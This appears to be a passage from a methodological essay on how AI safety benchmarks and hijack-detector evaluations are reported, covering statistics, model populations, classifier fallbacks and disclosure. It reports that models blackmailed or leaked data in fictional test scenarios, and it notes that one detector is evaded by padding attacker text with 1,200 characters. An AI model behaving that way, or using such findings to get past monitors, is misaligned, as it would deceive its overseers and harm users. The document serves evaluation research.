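Developers might reasonably object that they have to choose one model and can't weigh forty separate results. A broad score at least uses more evidence than any single test, and it could help them avoid a bad choice even if nobody can say exactly what it measures. Combined scores are common in other fields. For example, doctors assess newborns with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs that needn't be correlated. Bean and colleagues accept that combining several measures can be useful when no single one is adequate.

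The objection is right when one model does better on every measure. In the audit, o3-mini beats DeepSeek-V3 on R-Judge specificity, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, so any weighted average of the three puts it ahead. The weights matter when each model does better on some measures, which is common on safety benchmarks.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept they were meant to measure. Benchmarks of the same ability, such as reasoning, tended to rank the models similarly. Benchmarks of the same safety concept, such as bias, refusal or the detection of unsafe content, often correlated weakly and sometimes negatively. A concept like bias may have several parts that don't correlate, so Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the benchmarks are badly made. A developer still can't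 assume that two benchmarks with the same word in their titles are interchangeable.

Averaging scores for refusal and over-refusal can hide which kind of error a model makes. In their results, models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on the over-refusal benchmarks. An average of the two, like balanced accuracy, gives 0.5 both to a model that refuses everything and to one that refuses nothing.

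A broad score can also measure things other than safety. Desai and colleagues found that scores agreed more closely between benchmarks with the same scoring format than between benchmarks of the same concept. They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, follows models' reasoning ability more closely than it follows other measures of bias. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just be bad at reading the question. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

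It is harder to see what a broad score leaves out. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only risks that researchers had defined in advance. A pass rate was the main or only result for 79%, and just 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity. A rude reply and usable instructions for a weapon can each count as one failure in a pass rate. Only 38% of the benchmarks based their definitions on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and caution that their exact counts are indicative, but the proportions are large enough that modest coding errors wouldn't change the overall pattern.

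Yu and colleagues say that safety "is not a unitary concept" and recommend that each benchmark name the harms it targets and whose values define them. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reach a similar position after surveying 373 studies. They found no protocol that covers several aspects of safety and that developers apply consistently to the leading models. They recommend reporting ability, behaviour under attack and the developer's disclosures separately.

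Most products depend on only a few of the results, so reporting them separately needn't make it harder to choose a model. Averaging the three audited scores gives GPT-4.1-nano 0.72 and Nova-Pro 0.66. For an assistant that reads strangers' emails on behalf of a trusted employee, planted instructions are the main danger, and GPT-4.1-nano is the better choice, with an InjecAgent score of 0.94 against 0.60. For an agent that takes orders from anonymous members of the public, willingness to carry out harmful tasks matters more, and Nova-Pro is ahead on AgentHarm by 0.75 to 0.42, despite its lower average.

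## Stating the models a result covers and recording the whole claim

A safety result also has a model population, meaning the models and versions that produced it or that it is supposed to describe. Suppose a company tests a guard on 1,000 stored replies from older chatbots and then installs it to screen a new chatbot. The model population includes the guard being evaluated, the older chatbots that wrote the replies, and the new chatbot to which the company will apply the result. The guard's measured sensitivity applies to the new chatbot only if that chatbot's harmful replies are about as easy to detect as the old ones.

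A paper may identify only some of these models. *R-Judge* names the 11 language models it evaluated and the datasets that supplied its agent records, but not the models that acted in those records. A developer who uses the results to choose a monitor for a new agent is applying them to another model, the one running that agent.

### How results moved as the audit added models

The choice of models matters even more when researchers look for patterns across models, because each model counts as only one data point. In their July 2026 audit, Wang and colleagues first compared R-Judge specificity with AgentHarm safety on seven models and found a rank correlation of −0.64, but on 18 models the correlation was +0.02. With only the first seven, there seemed to be a trade-off in which models that wrongly flagged fewer harmless records were more willing to carry out harmful tasks.

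The seven models may not have been unusual. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is roughly what chance alone would produce. For two unrelated measures, the correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of models. This is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18.

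The larger panel doesn't prove that there is no trade-off, because 18 models give little statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect that exists). Wang and colleagues calculate that 18 models give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size is at least 0.62. A standard approximation gives the same figure and can also be used for other panel sizes.

| Number of models | Smallest correlation with an 80% chance of detection |
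|---|---|
| 7 | 0.89 |
| 18 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 0.43 |
| 85 | 0.30 |

If the true correlation were 0.4, a study of 18 models would miss it about two times in three.

Statistical significance doesn't guard against an unrepresentative panel, because significance tests assume that the models are a random sample, and the first nine that a team happens to run are not. On the first nine models in the audit, R-Judge specificity had a correlation of +0.85 with the MMLU knowledge test. If the two measures were unrelated, nine models would show such a strong correlation less than 1% of the time, so the result would have passed the usual test. On 20 models, the correlation was +0.16.

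The audit also compared models' general knowledge, measured by MMLU and GPQA, with how often they avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The researchers added models in two stages.

| Models | Number | Correlation between knowledge and avoiding misaligned acts |
|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 21 | −0.44 |
| First group added | 6 | +0.54 |
| Second group added | 13 | +0.01 |
| All added models | 19 | +0.07 |
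| All models | 40 | −0.16 |

The first row suggests that more capable models behave worse, but its interval runs from −0.85 to +0.09, so it doesn't establish that relation. The figure for all 40 models is much weaker, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, so the data don't show that the relation really weakened. The 19 added models are a cleaner check than all 40, which include the 21 that suggested the pattern. Those 19 show almost no relation.

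The correlation also differed in sign between developers. It was +0.71 among five Anthropic models and +0.59 among eight from OpenAI, but −0.90 among five Qwen models and −1.00 among four from Mistral. These groups are too small for the individual figures to be reliable. Models with similar knowledge scores behaved very differently: o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of its decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. A developer can't infer a model's behaviour in these scenarios from its general ability.

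### Shared developers and excluded models

The power calculation assumes that every model is independent, but models from one company often share training data and safety methods. Six OpenAI models therefore provide less information than six models from six companies. The comparison of R-Judge and AgentHarm covered 18 models from eight developers. The correlation was +0.02, but it ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 when the researchers removed one developer at a time. The correlation between InjecAgent and AgentHarm was steadier, at −0.33 on 19 models and between −0.51 and −0.23 in the same test. A paper should give the number of developers along with the number of models, and show how much the result depends on any one developer.

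Exclusion rules also affect which models a result covers. Wang and colleagues kept a model's R-Judge result only if at least 90% of its verdicts were valid. This rule removed Qwen3-32B from the original panel and later removed GPT-5, which gave valid verdicts on 20.1% of the records. In the expansion, they dropped Kimi-K2.6 and two Nemotron-3 models because these models gave too few usable answers on the knowledge tests or never finished reasoning. They attribute the exclusions in the expansion to incompatibilities between their test software and some of the services that supplied the models.

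None of these rules depended on whether a model's score supported a hypothesis, which protects against choosing convenient models. But the results cover only models whose output the software could read, so the rules exclude even a model that recognises risk well if it answers in an unexpected format.

A stopping rule can also limit which models a result covers. The possible link between R-Judge specificity and avoiding misaligned acts fell from +0.41 on 18 models to +0.23 on 25. The researchers had required at least 0.30 to continue, so they stopped running R-Judge on new models. They also did not test the added models on AgentHarm and InjecAgent, which require tools. The comparison of all three benchmarks therefore covers only models released in 2024 and 2025.

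### The models behind a classifier's test data

Tests of classifiers have the same problem, but the models that matter are the ones that produced the test items. For their October 2026 study of hijack detectors, Abbasi and colleagues took 2,294 hijacked and 392 benign sessions from AgentDojo, with five models acting as the agent. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o produced 81.3% of the hijacked sessions, so a detector's recall on this set is mostly its recall on hijacks of that model. Their other benchmark, AgentDrift, is even narrower because a version of Llama 3.3 70B generated every record.

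To check whether the dominance of GPT-4o explained their results, the researchers reweighted the hijacked sessions to match the mix of models in the benign ones. Their logistic regression, trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo, had an AUROC of 0.473 before reweighting and 0.486 after, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The researchers removed AgentDojo runs with fewer than two tool calls, which cut 38% of the benign runs but only 3% of the hijacked ones. This filter removed 77 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 132 benign runs. The false positive rate on the remaining sessions is therefore weak evidence about very short sessions, which may be common in a real product.

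The next table gives AUROC for four detectors. The middle column shows whether a detector can learn to recognise hijacks in AgentDojo, and the last column shows whether what it learned from AgentDrift carries over to AgentDojo.

| Detector | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained and tested on AgentDojo | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.879 | 0.797 | 0.473 |
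| Neural network that reads the sequence of calls | 0.936 | 0.840 | 0.513 |
| Neural network that reads the text of each step | 0.998 | 0.956 | 0.481 |
| Word-based classifier | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.520 |

All four detectors do far better than chance within each benchmark, but none does when transferred from AgentDrift to AgentDojo. The word-based classifier shows why near-perfect scores can be misleading. In AgentDrift's training data, the token "2026" appears in 74% of the benign records and only 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appears in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the benign ones. A search for those phrases therefore has an AUROC of 0.998, but an attacker could avoid it by choosing different words.

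AlignmentCheck, the published monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's goal, did much better on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.930 using Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 using Claude Sonnet 5.5. It needed no training on either benchmark. Its scores suggest that the trained detectors failed because of what they had learned from AgentDrift, not because hijacks in AgentDojo are hard to recognise. However, Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so these scores may be too high.

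The two benchmarks also differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definitions of a successful hijack, so the study can't show which difference caused the failure. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools appear in AgentDrift. Hiding the tool names in AgentDrift's test records made the logistic regression raise far more false alarms, and it also changed which detector ranked sessions better. The neural network that reads the sequence of calls beat the logistic regression when every tool was known, but with every tool hidden its AUROC was 0.674, against 0.787 for the logistic regression. The logistic regression moved ahead when roughly half of the tool calls involved unknown tools. A company whose agents use mostly new tools could therefore choose the worse detector by relying on the published ranking.

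### Scores that belong to a model and its safeguards

A score published under one model's name can include answers from another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how independent testers evaluated Claude Fable 5 after its 2026 launch. Anthropic's classifiers blocked some test questions, and testers could either count each block as a failure or let the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead.

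Vals AI, a company that tests models, published two GPQA Diamond scores for Fable 5. The model scored 93.18% with the fallback, ranking second, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, ranking 94th. The difference of 37.6 percentage points comes from questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Opus supplied about two in five of the correct answers behind the higher score.

Developers who have set up the fallback get roughly the higher score, and those who haven't get the lower one. Neither score measures how Fable 5 would perform without classifiers, because nobody outside Anthropic could see its answers to the blocked questions. Vals AI's overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, so someone who looked only at the average would have missed the drop in science.

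Testers can also overlook the fallback. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators ran Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, which recorded switches to Opus in a separate log rather than in the answer. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over. Part of that gap may come from differences between the tasks, because Opus took over only on those that triggered the classifiers.

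The ARC Prize Foundation published no verified score for Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to expose its private test questions. A model can therefore be missing from a comparison for reasons unrelated to its performance.

These scores also go out of date quickly, because Anthropic can retune the classifiers without changing the model, as it did for biology in August. A safety score for such a system likewise applies only to the model, its classifiers and any fallback model as they were on the date of the test.

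### A complete written claim

Together, these items make a record with nine fields. The table shows the record for GPT-4o, the best model in the original *R-Judge* paper. The paper doesn't print the four counts, but they follow from its class totals, recall and specificity, and they reproduce its F1 of 74.45.

| Field | GPT-4o on R-Judge |
|---|---|
| Target behaviour | Recognising when an agent's recorded actions create any of ten types of risk. Jailbreaks by the user are out of scope |
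| Role of the model | Verifier: it reads a finished record, writes an analysis, then prints "safe" or "unsafe" |
| Versions and dates | Model version gpt-4o-2024-05-13, on the 569-record version of the benchmark. **Not published:** date of the test, models that acted in the records |
| Source of items | 414 records from InjecAgent; the rest from ToolEmu, AgentMonitor and the researchers. 300 are unsafe and 269 safe |
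| Threshold | No adjustable score; the prompt fixes the operating point |
| Four counts | 255 true positives, 45 false negatives, 130 false positives, 139 true negatives. **Not published:** intervals |
| Judge errors | Human annotators supplied the labels and cross-checked them. **Not published:** how often they agreed |
| Unscored items | **Not published** |
| Assumed prevalence | **Not published** for real use; 52.7% in the test set |

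The missing intervals are easy to calculate. Sensitivity is 85.0%, with a 95% interval from 81% to 89%, and specificity is 51.7%, with an interval from 46% to 58%. A short written claim could then read as follows:

> In a test of 569 stored agent records, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o flagged 255 of 300 unsafe records and 130 of 269 safe ones. The result covers the prompt and records used in the test. Annotator agreement and the number of unlabelled outputs are unknown.

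The full claim is hardly longer than a sentence reporting an F1 of 74.45%, and it shows a developer that the monitor would flag nearly half of the safe records. If 2% of an agent's sessions were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, only 3.5% of the monitor's flags would be correct.

The version field matters because results for "GPT-4o" on R-Judge have varied. In the 2026 audit, a model listed only as GPT-4o had a specificity of 0.72 and a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which implies a sensitivity of about 0.82. That sensitivity is close to the original result, but the specificity is 20 percentage points higher, meaning the model passed about 55 more safe records. The audit used a release with two extra records, too few to explain the difference. A newer version of GPT-4o might explain it, but Wang and colleagues note that they couldn't fully control which version or service handled their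 requests.

The threshold field needs to include the exact prompt. When R-Judge added a list of risk types to GPT-4o's instructions, sensitivity rose from 85.0% to 89.7% and specificity fell from 51.7% to 30.5%. Someone who repeated the test with a slightly different prompt might wrongly conclude that the model had changed.

The source of the test items affects how well a result applies to a particular product. GPT-4o's F1 was 82.35 on records about everyday software and 48.44 on records about finance. Only 39 of the 126 finance records are unsafe, so flagging all 126 would have scored 47.3. A bank would learn little about GPT-4o's performance on finance records from its overall F1 of 74.45.

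Error rates can be misleading without the number of unscored items. R-Judge reports that Llama 2 models sometimes printed neither "safe" nor "unsafe". On the 155 records without a planted attack, the 7-billion-parameter version gave the right label for 18% of the unsafe records and 11% of the safe ones, both far below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The scoring probably counted a missing label as an error in both classes. If so, some of this model's "false positives" are records that it never flagged.

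*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) is a good example of what to publish in the judge-errors field. The paper tests whether agents become less safe when they can draw on memories of earlier tasks, using Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the judge. A human annotator checked 855 pairs of responses, one with memory and one without, and the paper reports all four counts for each condition.

| | Without memory | With memory |
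|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses flagged | 79 | 175 |
| Unsafe responses missed | 4 | 2 |
| Safe responses flagged | 35 | 112 |
| Safe responses passed | 737 | 566 |
| Unsafe share according to the judge | 13.3% | 33.6% |
| Unsafe share according to the annotator | 9.7% | 20.7% |

The judge's false positive rate was 4.5% without memory and 16.5% with it. As a result, memory raises the unsafe share by 20 percentage points in the judge's labels but only 11 in the annotator's. Memory still makes the agents less safe in this sample, but the judge's errors nearly double the apparent effect. Readers can work this out only because the paper gives separate counts for each condition, since the agreement rates of 95% and 87% don't show it.

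### What existing reporting standards cover

Several existing standards cover parts of this record. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes that developers release a one- or two-page document with each model that lists the model's version and date, intended and unsuitable uses, decision thresholds, and test results with their uncertainty. The paper also recommends reporting results for separate groups of people and for combinations of groups, because a good average can hide poor performance on one of them.

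In *BenchmarkCards*, Sokol, Daly and colleagues (2024) set out a template for describing a benchmark, much as a model card describes a model. It covers the benchmark's goal, data sources, annotation, scoring formula, limitations and unsuitable uses. They tested the template by interviewing potential users and asking benchmark creators to check cards generated from their own benchmark papers. A card for R-Judge could warn readers that a constant rule achieves 0.69. But the template has no fields for the details of a particular run, such as the threshold, the unscored outputs or the model version, so readers may be unable to interpret a result even when the benchmark's card is complete.

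STARD, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, is a closer counterpart from medicine. Researchers who follow it report a table of test results against the reference diagnosis, confidence intervals, the cut-off and whether they chose it in advance, and any missing or inconclusive results. For a safety classifier, the table corresponds to the four counts, the cut-off to the threshold, and the missing or inconclusive results to the unscored items. STARD covers studies of patients, so safety researchers would also have to report the models that generated the test items and any fallback model.

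Abbasi and colleagues end their study with seven recommendations for testing hijack detectors:

1. Report AUROC together with precision at a fixed threshold and stated attack rates, plus a version of AUPRC adjusted to those rates.
2. Describe the safe items, and give the false positive rate for each kind and the recall for each pattern of attack.
3. Report what share of the test's tool calls involve tools seen in training, and include a test with many new tools.
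4. Fix thresholds without looking at the test data.
5. Include a simple text-based detector as a baseline, and test cues that an attacker can change.
6. When testing on a new benchmark, also train and test the detector within that benchmark, and state how failed attacks were labelled.
7. Test published and untrained monitors in the same way.

The third, fifth and sixth recommendations require new experiments, which no reporting form can replace. A paper could fill in all nine fields accurately for the word-based classifier on AgentDrift, and readers would still not know that the classifier had learned the benchmark's templates. But the recommendations omit judge errors, unscored items and the versions of the models that generated the records. A developer choosing a detector needs both the complete record and a test on different data.

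### Objections to fuller disclosure

Leaderboards have to rank models, which is harder when a table has many columns, and each company can advertise the column in which its model does best. A leaderboard can avoid these problems by choosing one measure in advance for the ranking, such as recall at a stated false positive rate, and linking each entry to its full record. The four counts take up little space, and readers with other priorities can use them to calculate their own measure. Fable 5 ranked both second and 94th on the same test, depending on what was counted, so even a ranking based on a single number is unclear until the leaderboard explains what that number counts.

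The speed at which models and classifiers change is a stronger argument for recording dates and versions than against it. A detailed record is often out of date when it appears, but a dated result remains correct for the system it describes. Without a date, readers may apply the result to a system that no longer exists.

Software can fill in most of the record, and repeating a test on stored items is often quick. According to *R-Judge*, one pass through all 569 items generally took less than an hour with a commercial model and about an hour and a half with an open model on a single graphics processor. Human labels cost more than automatic tests. Researchers can reuse the labels for stored items, but they need some new ones when a judge grades a new model's outputs. A reasonable compromise is to rerun the automatic tests after every update and refresh the human labels less often, recording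 a separate date for each.

The most serious objection is that error rates could help attackers, especially if they show which kinds of attack a classifier misses. For example, Abbasi and colleagues' logistic regression detector relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned to the agent. When they added 1,200 characters to the attacker's text, the detector's recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. They didn't test whether the longer attacks would still hijack an agent, but an attacker would gain far more from learning about this weakness than from learning that the detector misses 23% of hijacks overall.

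Researchers can publish error rates without publishing every detail behind them. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, reported how often ten guard models missed each type of attack but withheld the detailed attack templates. Even a category can tell an attacker what to try first, for example if a guard often misses requests framed as corporate work. Mitchell and colleagues likewise accept that some details in a model card may be sensitive, and don't require companies to reveal proprietary methods.

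How much to withhold should depend on the harm. For insults or spam, attackers are unlikely to learn much from miss rates by category that they couldn't discover by trying. For biological weapons, a developer could reasonably show the detailed miss rates only to a government institute or an outside auditor, and publish an overall figure or an upper limit. The case for withholding false positive rates is much weaker, because attackers can't use them to learn which harmful requests get through, and users with legitimate work need them to judge whether the product will work for them.
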